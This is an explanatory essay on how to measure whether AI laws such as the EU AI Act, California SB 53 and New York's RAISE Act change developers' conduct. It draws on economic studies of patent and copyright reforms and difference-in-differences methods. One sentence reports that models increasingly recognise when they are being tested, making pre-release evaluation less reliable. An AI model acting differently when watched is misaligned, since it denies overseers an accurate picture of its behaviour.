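# Measuring Whether AI Regulation Changes What Developers Do

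## What would show that an AI law changed what developers do?

Measuring the effect of an AI law means estimating the difference between what developers did under the law and what they would have done without it. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have adopted rules for companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what these rules require is disclosure, such as a published policy on severe risks, a report with each new model, and a notice to a public office after a serious incident. Some also require a company to reduce the risks it finds, or at least to follow its own policy.

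Legislators hope that a company required to describe its safety tests will run better ones, or will hold back a model that does badly on them. But the company could also file the paperwork and change nothing else. Economists faced the same uncertainty when governments changed patent law, because a rise in patents could mean either more inventing or merely more filing. Their methods for telling the two apart also apply to AI companies, though imperfectly.

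### Four things a law can change

An AI law can change documents, internal procedures, decisions about particular models, and harm. Evidence that one of these changed is weak evidence that the others did.

Documents are the easiest evidence to study because they are public and dated. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, to publish a safety framework that explains how they will test for and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, usually called a system card or model card, that summarises their risk assessments. Researchers can count these documents, grade them and track them over time.

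*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the EU's AI Act. It found about 1,500 in over four million repository descriptions, one million discussions and 73 million change logs. Most of the statements about compliance concerned who was responsible for it and left out how anyone achieved it. Because the search only covered text that names the Act, it would miss a developer who improved its documentation without mentioning the Act, and would include one who pasted in a sentence about compliance but changed nothing else.

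Internal procedures include who runs the tests, how much time they get, who can stop a release, and how well the company guards a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Outsiders know about these mostly from the company's own descriptions, but regulators may know more. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has spent a year in "technical compliance dialogues", as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them. In these, it receives information from developers and presses them to improve how they assess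 and reduce risk. If anyone has a record of procedures changing under a law, it is probably the AI Office.

Decisions about models are choices to train, delay, release, or restrict access to a model. Releases are public, but a decision not to train a model leaves no public trace, and a delay is visible only if the company had already announced a date.

The laws are ultimately meant to reduce harm, but harm is the hardest measure to use. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Incidents of that size are so rare that there will most likely be none on record before or after the law, whether or not it has any effect. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but once the law requires companies to report them, the number on record rises even if the number that happen stays the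 same.

### The counterfactual

Measuring an AI law's effect means comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the law, which is called the counterfactual. A comparison of conduct before and after the law doesn't isolate its effect, because other things change in the meantime. The counterfactual can't be observed, so every method has to estimate it, and the methods differ in the assumptions they require.

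What developers would do without AI laws is unusually close to what those laws require. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and SB 53 was not yet law for most of that year. A researcher who counted frameworks in 2024 and again in 2026 would see a rise, but would be wrong to credit SB 53 with most of it.

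*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes for advanced models through June 2026. It shows that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For instance, California's legislature added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers now only have to disclose how far they involved such evaluators. A law that passes this way requires little that large companies were not already doing, so its effect on them may well be small even if they all comply fully. Illinois S.B. 315, which had recently won approval when CSIS made its comparison, may be a more informative test than its better-known counterparts because it keeps outside evaluation as a firm duty.

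Developers also change their behaviour as AI capabilities advance, with or without a law. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and the systems of late 2026 are well past that. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August of that year. A before-and-after comparison around that date would lead to the wrong conclusion that the EU's duties caused safeguards that the companies' own policies had triggered.

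The error can also run in the other direction. According to the same source, reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. If the quality of safety testing fell in the year after a law took effect, the law might still have helped, because the quality might have fallen further without it.

### Difference-in-differences

The standard repair is to find developers whom the law does not cover and use them to estimate what would have happened anyway. Take an invented example. A law obliges some developers to publish their safety test results and leaves the rest alone. Before the law, the covered developers publish results for 50% of their releases; afterwards, for 80%. The simple estimate of the law's effect is 30 percentage points. Over the same months, however, the uncovered developers go from 40% to 60% with no law pushing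 them. Something else (customers asking for results, perhaps, or one company copying another) was raising publication across the industry. Difference-in-differences subtracts that common change:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{covered}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{covered}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{uncovered}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{uncovered}}_{\text{before}})$$

$$(80 - 50) - (60 - 40) = 10$$

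Here Y is the percentage of releases with published results. If the covered group had risen by the same 20 points as the uncovered group, it would have reached 70%. It actually reached 80%, so the corrected estimate of the law's effect is 10 points, a third of the simple estimate.

The two groups need not resemble each other at the start. In the example the covered developers began ten points ahead, which does no damage, since only changes enter the formula. What the method does need is parallel trends: the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the law. To see how much rests on it, write D for the change the covered developers would have shown had there been no law, and U for the change the uncovered developers did show. Then

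$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} + (D - U)$$

With U at 20 points, the estimate of 10 is right only if D is also 20. If the covered developers' figure would have risen by 30 points without the law, the law had no effect. If it would have risen by only 15, the law's effect was 15 points, which is more than the estimate.

This is a particular worry with AI because the laws cover the developers with the most capable models. Those developers are therefore the first to reach the warning levels in their own safety frameworks, and journalists and governments watch them most closely. For these reasons, their publication and testing would increase faster than a small company's even without regulation, so D would exceed U and the estimate would overstate the law's effect.

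Researchers usually check the assumption by looking at earlier trends. If, in the invented example, the covered group had risen from 30% to 50% in the period before the law while the uncovered group rose from 20% to 40%, the matching increases would be encouraging. They still wouldn't test the assumption itself, which is about what the covered group would have done afterwards without the law.

A smaller problem is that "changed equally" depends on the units. The uncovered group's move from 40% to 60% is a rise of 20 points, but it is also a rise by half. Adding 20 points to the covered group's starting 50% gives a counterfactual of 70%, so its actual 80% implies that the law had an effect of 10 points. If the covered group would instead have risen by half, its counterfactual is 75% and the effect is 5 points. The data can't show which assumption is right, so the analyst has to argue for one.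 The choice matters little when the two groups start at similar levels, but when a giant company is compared with a start-up, it can change the estimate by more than the law's effect.

The formula is also reliable only if the law did not affect the uncovered developers and the covered ones had not already adjusted by the baseline measurement. Both conditions are doubtful in an industry with so few firms, all watching one another.

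### Three kinds of rule

The evidence needed also depends on the rule. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or send it to a regulator. It almost always produces new documents if companies obey it, so the documents alone show little beyond compliance. Researchers still need to find out whether having to publish changes procedures or decisions, for instance because staff dislike signing their names to a thin report.

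A compute threshold determines which developers a law's other duties apply to. It is set as an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In SB 53, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. This is useful to researchers because it sorts developers into covered and uncovered groups. Companies can also plan around the threshold, and if some keep a model just below it to avoid the duties, the law has changed what they do.

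The EU's safety rule requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can enforce it by demanding information or access to the model, fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or asking the developer to withdraw the model from the market. California's SB 53 makes a large developer liable for up to a million dollars per violation if it fails to comply with its own safety framework, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The company therefore writes the standard that the state enforces. This could hold a company to a promise it would otherwise have dropped under commercial pressure, but it could equally lead companies to promise less. Companies could comply fully in either case, so counting violations would reveal very little about the law's effect. An evaluator would also have to compare the frameworks'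 wording before and after the law.

Real laws mix these types. SB 53 contains all three, so an estimate of "the effect of SB 53" combines several effects that might point in different directions.

### Before and after which date?

Comparing what developers do before and after a law requires a dividing date, and each law has several. The enactment date is when a legislature or president adopts the law. The effective date is when its duties begin to apply. The enforcement date is when penalties become possible.

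| Law | Enactment | Effective date | Enforcement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025) | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 (no separate date) |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | January 2027 |
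| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023, as instructions to federal agencies | No separate date; repeal on 20 January 2025 |

The EU's row is the most complicated. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is dated 13 June 2024 and, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, entered into force that August, a year before developers of general-purpose models had any duties under it. The European Union's *Article 113* applies the chapter on those models from 2 August 2025 but delays Article 101, on fines, until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, took effect on 27 July and extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*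 (2026) points out that the omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models, and notes that older models get two extra years. That exception could be useful for a study, since one company may have a model that is subject to the duties and an older one that is not yet.

A researcher who believes only the threat of fines matters might measure the EU AI Act's effect from August 2026. That would count a full year of compliance dialogues as part of the "before" period. The Commission expected continuity, because most of the relevant developers had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the dialogues were to continue as they were or intensify. The measured effect could therefore be near zero even if the Act had changed a great deal since August 2025.

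California's timeline is simpler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date, and the statute sets no later date for penalties. The effective date is barely three months after the law was signed and only five months after the EU's. The largest developers fall under both laws, so a change in their conduct during 2026 could be a response to either or both.

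The date an AI law is enacted can be a misleading starting point for measuring its effects, as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the act from its passage in June 2025 through Governor Kathy Hochul's signature that December to the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new text cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million and defined a large developer by revenue instead of compute. A study that tracked developers' responses from December 2025 would be measuring reactions to a law that never applied to anyone. The amended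 version had still not taken effect in early December 2026.

The federal order is the only one of the four to have ended. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records that President Trump revoked President Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. In principle, a repeal is as useful for measurement as a new law. If the order had been holding some practice in place, the practice should have weakened after January 2025. But companies might have kept it up out of habit, or because the EU's duties were already scheduled.

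In February 2026, when SB 53 had applied for about a month and EU fines were still half a year away, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was "too early to assess in detail" how new requirements in places such as California and South Korea would affect companies' risk management or the actual risks. Information was also missing. Few outsiders had checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, no standard external audit existed, and nobody knew how far companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. An estimate of what the laws added would have to use those commitments as its baseline.

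## What did economists learn when patent law changed?

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a fixed number of years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Governments grant patents because they expect protected profits to draw firms into research they would otherwise skip. They have changed the rules many times, and each change lets economists check whether research changed in response. Firms usually changed their patent filings almost at once. The effect on research was harder to measure. The first careful studies found no response, and a later one found a large response that began years before the new law applied.

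### The number that patent policy needs

The economist William Nordhaus set out the basic trade-off in 1969. Longer patents make more projects worth starting, and the public gains the resulting inventions. But firms also charge monopoly prices for longer on inventions they would have made anyway, and some customers who could have afforded the competitive price go without. The best patent term is the one at which the value of the new inventions from an extra year equals the loss from high prices.

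Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, gives a simplified version of the model, in which a firm goes ahead with a project only if

$$p \times \min(t, T) \times \pi \ge c$$

Here p is the probability that the research succeeds, t is the patent term, T is the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, π is the yearly profit under protection, and c is the cost of the research. (The model assumes that profits grow at the rate at which the firm discounts the future, so a late year counts as much as an early one.)

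Suppose a project costs 100 million dollars, has a 10% chance of success and would earn 55 million a year. With 17 years of patent protection, its expected earnings are 0.1 × 17 × 55 = 93.5 million, less than its cost, so the firm declines. With 20 years they are 110 million, and the firm goes ahead. A project with the same cost and odds that would earn 80 million a year is worth starting under either term, so the three extra years only raise prices for the public. But if its product would be obsolete after eight years, its expected earnings are 64 million, and no patent term would make it worth starting.

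The case for a longer patent term depends on how many research projects are just short of profitable under the current one. Economists express this as the elasticity of research with respect to the patent term, which is the percentage by which research rises when the term gets 1% longer. Going from 17 to 20 years lengthens the term by about 18%, so with an elasticity of 0.5, research would rise by about 9%. With an elasticity of zero, the longer term would raise prices without producing any new inventions.

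The elasticity is hard to measure because it depends on projects that nobody started. Researchers can count the drugs that reached the market but not the ones a firm dropped because a 17-year patent was too short. Decisions not to train an AI model are similarly missing from the record.

Economists can also ask firms directly how much their inventions depend on patents. Williams recounts a 1986 survey in which Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in twelve industries what share of their recent inventions they would not have developed without patents. The share reached 30% only in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. In two larger surveys, firms in most industries rated secrecy or being first to market above patents for protecting inventions. Firms that profit from patents have a reason to exaggerate their importance, so the low figures in other industries are probably more believable than the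 high ones. The results also suggest that a reform covering all of manufacturing could have a real effect in two industries but barely change the average across manufacturing.

### Japan in 1988: new paperwork, same research

Until 1988, a Japanese patent covered a single claim, or statement of what the inventor owns. Companies protected an invention by filing many thin patents around it, which critics called the sashimi system. A reform that took effect in January 1988 let applicants put many claims into one patent. *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2001) studied how 307 publicly traded Japanese manufacturers behaved after the reform.

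The reform was a good test because most of the pressure for it came from the United States, whose companies had complained about the old system. One of them, Fusion Systems, had protected a microwave lamp with 20 Japanese patents, then found that Mitsubishi Electric had filed 139 in closely related technologies. If Japanese companies had instead lobbied for broader patents because they were planning more research, research would have risen afterwards whether or not the law had any effect.

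The reform made protection cheaper. Using the 1996 fee schedule and the 1993 average of 3.77 claims per patent, Sakakibara and Branstetter calculated that covering a typical invention cost about 2.5 million yen over a patent's life, compared with 8.1 million if each claim had needed its own patent. Lower cost alone would have led firms to put the same ideas into fewer patents, but patent managers at large companies told Sakakibara and Branstetter that the new patents also covered ground the old ones could not, because examiners had often rejected a second patent that was too similar to the first.

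Firms clearly noticed the change, since the number of claims per application jumped in 1988, most sharply in chemistry and pharmaceuticals, while growth in the number of applications slowed. Research spending showed no similar jump. It had been climbing since the early 1980s, dipped below that trend in 1988 and 1989, picked up again in 1990, and stopped rising when recession arrived in 1992.

The reform covered every Japanese firm at once, so this part of the study could only compare firms before and after it. If something else was reducing research spending in 1988, a flat trend could hide an effect of the reform. The two economists therefore checked the firms that should have responded most. Companies with many patents before the reform raised their research spending less than the others did, and companies that used the most claims per patent didn't raise it more either. Among 26 drug companies,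 which had also gained up to five extra years of protection for time lost in safety testing, there was no statistically significant increase, although 26 firms are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Japanese patent counts were a poor measure of invention, since the reform had changed what one patent contained. Counts of US patents taken out by Japanese companies were better, because American patent law did not change much around 1988 and those companies were taking out roughly a quarter of all US patents. If the reform had produced more inventions, some should have appeared among those patents. Japanese patenting in the US rose through the 1980s but did not accelerate after the reform, and later patents cited the post-reform inventions no more often than the earlier ones.

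The managers explained that the people who understood the new law were not the people choosing projects. Companies contracted much of their patent drafting out to agents (one sent out more than 90%), and even where staff did it in-house, the patent department often had little contact with the research department. An AI company would produce the same pattern if its lawyers wrote its safety framework while its engineers carried on as before. Its documents would visibly change on the date of the law, but its testing would stay the same.

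### Sixty countries and one patent office

A single reform may be a special case. Lerner (2002), in *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, identified 177 patent reforms between 1852 and 1998 in the sixty countries with the largest economies. He included changes in whether a country offered patents at all or for a class of products such as medicines, how long patents lasted, what they cost, and how soon an owner had to put the invention to use. He left out changes in how much one patent could cover, such as Japan's, because they change what a patent count measures.

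No comparable figures for research spending go back that far, so Lerner had to infer research from patents. But a reform can raise patent filings without increasing research, because stronger patents give a country's firms more reason to file at home for inventions they already have. Lerner therefore counted those firms' filings in Great Britain, where patent policy was fairly stable over the period and the patent office had recorded applicants' nationality since 1884. A reform in Argentina does not make a British patent more valuable to an Argentine firm, so a rise in Argentine filings in Britain would suggest that Argentine firms had more to patent.

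He compared filings two years before each reform with filings two years after, and subtracted the growth he would have expected from an index of ten countries with long records:

$$\text{adjusted change} = A_{+2} - A_{-2} \times \frac{I_{+2}}{I_{-2}}$$

A is the number of applications and I is the index. Suppose a country's residents filed 100 applications in Britain before a reform and 115 after, while the index rose by 20%. The adjusted change is 115 − 120 = −5. This is difference-in-differences, and it assumes that filings would have grown by the same percentage as elsewhere without the reform.

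In the raw figures, residents of countries that strengthened patent protection filed more at home afterwards, but with the adjustment, their filings fell both at home and in Britain. Foreigners' filings in the reforming countries rose with or without the adjustment, so the reforms were at least big enough for companies to notice. The foreign firms were most likely protecting inventions they already had.

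Four years may be too short for research begun in response to a reform to produce a patent, but Lerner reports that longer windows made little difference to his comparisons between countries. The timing of reforms is a bigger problem, because governments may change their laws when domestic invention is already slowing. Lerner tried to address this with an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation in which countries reformed, but considers it only a partial solution. His graphs also show filings starting to shift before the reforms, many of which governments had discussed for years.

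Richer countries responded more. Lerner estimated that strengthening patents led to 636 more British applications than a weakening or mixed reform did in countries with three-quarters of the richest country's income per head, but made no difference in countries with a quarter of it. The average British count in a reform year was only 739, so 636 is hard to believe as a typical effect, and the direction of the estimate deserves more weight than its size.

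### The American term change of 1995

Until June 1995, an American patent expired 17 years after the patent office granted it. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that came with the founding of the World Trade Organization, required a term of at least 20 years, and Congress set the new term at 20 years from filing. An owner can enforce a patent only once the office has granted it, so time spent waiting for the grant now shortened the protection. The gain from the new rule was therefore three years minus the wait.

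| Wait between filing and grant | Protected years, old rule | Protected years, new rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 | 19 | +2 |
| 2 years | 17 | 18 | +1 |
| 3 years | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 years | 17 | 15 | −2 |

The rule changed for everyone on the same day, but the patent office took much longer to process applications in some technologies than in others. The change was therefore a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some groups more than others, almost as if by chance. In *Did TRIPS Spur Innovation?*, Abrams (2009) used recent waiting times to estimate how much inventors in each technology class could expect to gain. He then checked whether patenting rose more after June 1995 in the classes where the expected gain was larger.

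An extra 114 days of protection was associated with about seven more patents a month, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The average was about 34, so this was a rise of 21%. Abrams called the size of the effect "inordinately high" and calculated an elasticity of around three by comparing the 21% with a total extension of about 7%. But the 21% corresponds to an extension of 114 days, which is less than 2% of a 17-year term, so the implied elasticity is more like eleven. An effect that large suggests that something other than the term was affecting the counts. The citation-weighted result was also no longer statistically significant when he looked more than half a year either side of the change.

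The most likely explanation is a rush to file before the law took effect. Congress passed it in December 1994, and any application filed before 8 June 1995 received the longer of the old and new terms. Inventors who expected to lose protection therefore had a strong reason to file before the deadline, and those who expected to gain had no reason to wait. Applications spiked just before June, most sharply in the patent classes with the least to gain, and then dropped. Filings in those classes looked weak after the law partly because inventors had already filed. Abrams left out the data closest to the deadline, but acknowledged that his estimate would be too high if the rush had lasted longer than the period he excluded.

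In *Patent Term, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*, a manuscript that the *Review of Economic Studies* posted in January 2026, Bertolotti (2025) argues that the response to the coming law lasted two and a half years. Abrams had relied on news reports showing that ratification was in doubt until late 1994. But executives from IBM and Pfizer sat on the committee that advised the American negotiators, in August 1992 an official commission recommended a patent term of 20 years from filing, and that November a trade deal between the US and the EU removed much of the doubt about the wider agreement. Bertolotti therefore dates the start of the response to late 1992.

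Two of his 621 technical fields show how much this matters. In the biosynthesis of chemicals, 43% of patents had been taking more than three years to grant, compared with 1% in door hinges, so inventors in biosynthesis had a good chance of losing protection. The table shows the change in monthly patent filings in the year from August 1995, measured from each baseline.

| Baseline | Biosynthesis of chemicals | Door hinges | Difference |
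|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1992, before the news | +6.7 | +1.8 | +4.9 |
| April 1994 to March 1995, as in Abrams | −8.3 | −0.6 | −7.7 |

Patenting in biosynthesis, a field that stood to lose protection, fell relative to door hinges when measured from the year before the law, as if shorter protection had discouraged invention, but rose relative to door hinges when measured from 1992. The results differ because inventors anticipated the law and filed 15 extra biosynthesis patents a month in the year before it, which raised the later baseline.

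Across all the fields, each additional percentage point in the chance of losing protection raised patenting by 1.4% before the law took effect. A field where that chance was one standard deviation (about 8 points) higher would have patented roughly 11% more. Bertolotti found no sign that patenting in the exposed fields was following a different trend before the news.

This could still have been a rush of paperwork, so he also looked at the research budgets of 2,410 listed American firms. Firms whose past patents were in the exposed fields spent more on research, by 1.9% in 1993 for each percentage point of exposure, and the quality of their patents did not fall. Inventors seem to have sped up real projects so they could file under the old rule. The exposed fields stayed ahead for at least five years after June 1995, probably because other researchers built on the early inventions, but the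 difference disappeared after 2000.

Bertolotti's explanation is that inventors wanted the longer term and hurried to get it, so this result does not show that the threat of shorter patents promotes innovation. To find the effect of the term itself, he controlled for how much each field had been patenting in the preceding two and a half years. This reversed the sign of the estimate, and one more year of protection went with 20.9% more innovation, an elasticity of about 3.6. This estimate is less secure than his evidence on anticipation because it depends on having correctly modelled how one burst of invention feeds the next, and on replacing each field's own fixed level with a few measured characteristics. The raw difference between fields has the opposite sign.

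A study of the EU's AI Act would run the same risk as Abrams if its baseline were spring 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began. Any companies that had already changed their testing to prepare would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

### What else applicants changed

Unlike the old rule, the new one shortened a patent's protection by a day for each day the application was delayed, so applicants had a reason to move faster. Lemus and Marshall (2018), in *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, found that large companies in the drug industry cut the time to patent approval by 10.8%, or 170 days. They did this partly by claiming less. Their applications had about 7.5% fewer independent claims, which set a patent's outer limits, and the descriptions had 12% fewer words and 11% fewer figures.

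Across all industries, large applicants also cut their use of continuations, which are follow-up filings that prolong an examination, by 48%. Lemus and Marshall estimate that this saved the patent office about 263,000 hours in 1995 and 1996. They could not tell whether the shorter descriptions were more concise or left out details that other inventors would have wanted. If they left out such details, a law about how long patents last also reduced the knowledge that patents made public, and counting patents would not have revealed that effect.

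Lemus and Marshall compared applications from before and after June 1995, leaving out those filed from December 1994 to September 1995. Bertolotti argues that this exclusion is too narrow, because inventors with slow applications had been rushing to file since 1992 and the "before" group would contain too many of them. But the effects grew when Lemus and Marshall extended the data back to 1991, so the early rush probably doesn't explain them.

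Sukhatme and Cramer (2019), in *Who Cares About Patents?*, used the same change to find out which industries value the last years of a patent. They split the waiting time of 407,707 patents into delay caused by the patent office and delay caused by the applicant, mainly from slow replies to rejections. Applicants sped up by about 4% on average. Drug and chemical companies responded most, especially in genetics, and makers of mechanical inventions responded less. Some software applicants also sped up, which few people expected. The software finding is less certain, because Lemus and Marshall, after allowing for the rush to file, found no significant change in response times in the computer industry and a drop of about 6% in pharmaceuticals. The industries that sped up also paid more often to keep their patents in force, so the measure does seem to reflect how much they valued the last years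 of a patent.

### Copyright and Italian opera

The American reform changed the 17-year term of protection by a year or two. The effects of a much larger change, from no protection to some, should be easier to detect. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, studied such a change in Napoleonic Italy, where some states acquired copyright and others did not, depending on the timing of Napoleon's military victories. They compared changes in opera production between the two groups of states. Copyright led to significantly more new operas, and the operas were better, judging by their immediate success and how long they stayed in performance.

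The design is attractive because some states had copyright as a result of a military campaign, not because their governments timed the law to how many operas composers were about to write. Spillover, an effect of the law on those it does not cover, is still possible. If composers moved to the states with copyright, the comparison would count each of them twice, as a gain in one place and a loss in the other. The study also tests the effect of having copyright at all, so it provides little evidence on whether adding a decade to an existing term would produce more operas.

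### Does the world market explain the null results?

Opera houses in Napoleonic Italy responded to protection, but Japanese manufacturers apparently did not. Williams argues that studies comparing countries are biased towards finding no effect, because firms invent for a world market. A longer patent in a small country adds little to what an invention earns worldwide, so even firms that value patents highly will hardly react. If the reforming country is large, foreign firms that sell there also gain, so comparing domestic and foreign inventors misses any response they share.

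A rough formula shows the size of the problem. Let s be the share of their worldwide profits that domestic firms earn in the reforming country, and f the share that foreign firms earn there. Then, if both respond equally to worldwide profits,

$$\text{estimated elasticity} = (s - f) \times \text{true elasticity}$$

Suppose domestic firms earn 40% of their profits in a country and foreign firms earn 25% of theirs there. In a comparison of the two groups, a true elasticity of 1 would show up as 0.15, which ordinary noise in the data could easily hide.

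This explains much of Lerner's results. Most of his sixty countries were small markets, and the larger response in richer countries makes sense if their reforms were worth more to inventors. (Income per head is only a rough guide to market size, and he had other reasons to expect the same pattern.) But the bias can only shrink a positive effect, so it cannot explain why residents' filings fell unless foreign firms depend on the reforming country more than its own firms do. Lerner suggests one possible reason for the fall is that foreign drug companies moved in after some reforms and hired researchers away from local firms.

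This explanation is much weaker for Japan, which was one of the world's largest economies. Sakakibara and Branstetter compared Japanese firms only with each other and with their own past, so foreign firms could not bias the comparison. If the Japanese firms earned half their profits at home, the bias would halve the response, but the firms with the most patents should still have responded more than the rest. The gap between patent departments and laboratories is a better explanation, as is the possibility that the broader patents were worth less to firms than the managers said.

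Drug research gives a sharper test. Kyle and Qian (2014), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation*, report earlier work by Kyle and Anita McGahan on how research changed as countries adopted the patent rules that TRIPS required. Research increased on diseases that affect rich and poor countries alike, but not on diseases found almost entirely in poor ones. Poor countries make up nearly all of the world market for the second group, so dilution cannot explain the lack of response. Nordhaus's condition can, because when patients can't pay, the yearly profit is so small that even 20 years of protection do not cover the cost of the research.

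The 1995 American studies avoid the problem because they compare technologies within one very large market, where foreign and domestic inventors faced the same rule. They are also the ones that found a response. Williams and her co-authors have looked for similar variation among cancer drugs within a single market.

AI developers also build one product for the world, but a legal duty applies in full however small the market that imposes it. A longer patent in Belgium adds only Belgian profits, whereas the EU's duties cover any general-purpose model placed on the European market. A risk assessment done for Europe covers the same model everywhere else, so one jurisdiction's law could change a developer's conduct worldwide. Comparing European with American developers would miss most of that effect, because both sell in Europe.

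## What did gene patents and cancer trials add?

The 1995 term change let economists compare inventions under one country's law instead of comparing countries. They have since made similar comparisons using other differences in protection within the United States. American law gives every invention the same 20-year patent term, but the protection an owner actually gets varies a good deal. A court may strike a patent down halfway through its term, and a drug may spend most of its term in clinical trials.

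Most of this work is about follow-on innovation, which is economists' term for research and products that build on an earlier invention. The studies of Japan and of the American term change tested whether the prospect of a stronger patent draws firms into research. An existing patent can also affect the next inventor, who may need the owner's permission. Suppose one company controls a gene sequence and another has an idea for a diagnostic test that uses it. If they agree on a licence before the second company spends its money, the test goes ahead and they split the profit. If they can't agree, nobody develops it.

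### Celera's two-year head start

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post each sequence online within 24 hours. In 1998 Craig Venter set up a private company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome in three years. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Some genes were therefore available only from Celera for up to two years. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used those genes to measure how a short period of protection affected later research.

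Celera protected its data by contract. Anyone could look at the sequences after agreeing not to pass them on or use them commercially, and academics could publish work based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid between 5 and 15 million dollars a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Everyone knew the genes would be free by 2003, but Venter said the companies "didn't want to wait for it."

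Celera's terms covered 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for a time. Williams compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted scientific papers and recorded whether scientists had linked it to a trait or disease and whether any laboratory listed a diagnostic test that used it. The two right-hand columns of the table show the shortfall for Celera genes as a percentage of the average for all genes, before and after adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001.

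| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Shortfall | Shortfall after allowing for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 40% | 15% |
| Any known link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% |

The main threat to the comparison is that Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start. Part of the public project targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and Celera had exclusive control only of genes the public project had not yet reached. Scientists had also published less on Celera's genes before anyone had sequenced them, which supports this concern. Adjusting for this difference removes more than half of the shortfall in papers but barely changes the shortfall in known links.

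Williams summarises the effect as a fall of 20 to 30%, a fair middle range for estimates from about 12% to 35%. However, she uses the unadjusted gaps to calculate that Celera's terms led to 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer diagnostic tests. The adjusted gaps imply roughly 550 fewer papers and 24 fewer tests.

Two further tests avoid comparing Celera's genes with better ones. In one, Williams followed each gene over time, using difference-in-differences with the end of protection as the event. Once a gene became free, scientists published about 0.11 more papers a year on it, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. The rise came in the first free year and lasted. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications would have jumped and then dropped.

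The other test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which genes came later, so the extra year of protection was close to random. The number of papers on the late group soon caught up, but a smaller share of the late genes had a known link to a trait or disease until the data ended in 2009. Not every yearly gap was statistically significant. Still, the pattern is consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research on a gene for each extra year of protection, and I find no simpler explanation.

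None of this measures the total amount of research. If a geneticist switched from a Celera gene to a public one, the comparison counts the switch twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. Comparing Italian states double-counts a composer who moved to one with copyright in the same way. Celera may also have sped up the whole field, because the public project moved its finishing date up to 2003 after the company appeared. Williams takes Celera's entry as given and estimates only the later effect of its terms.

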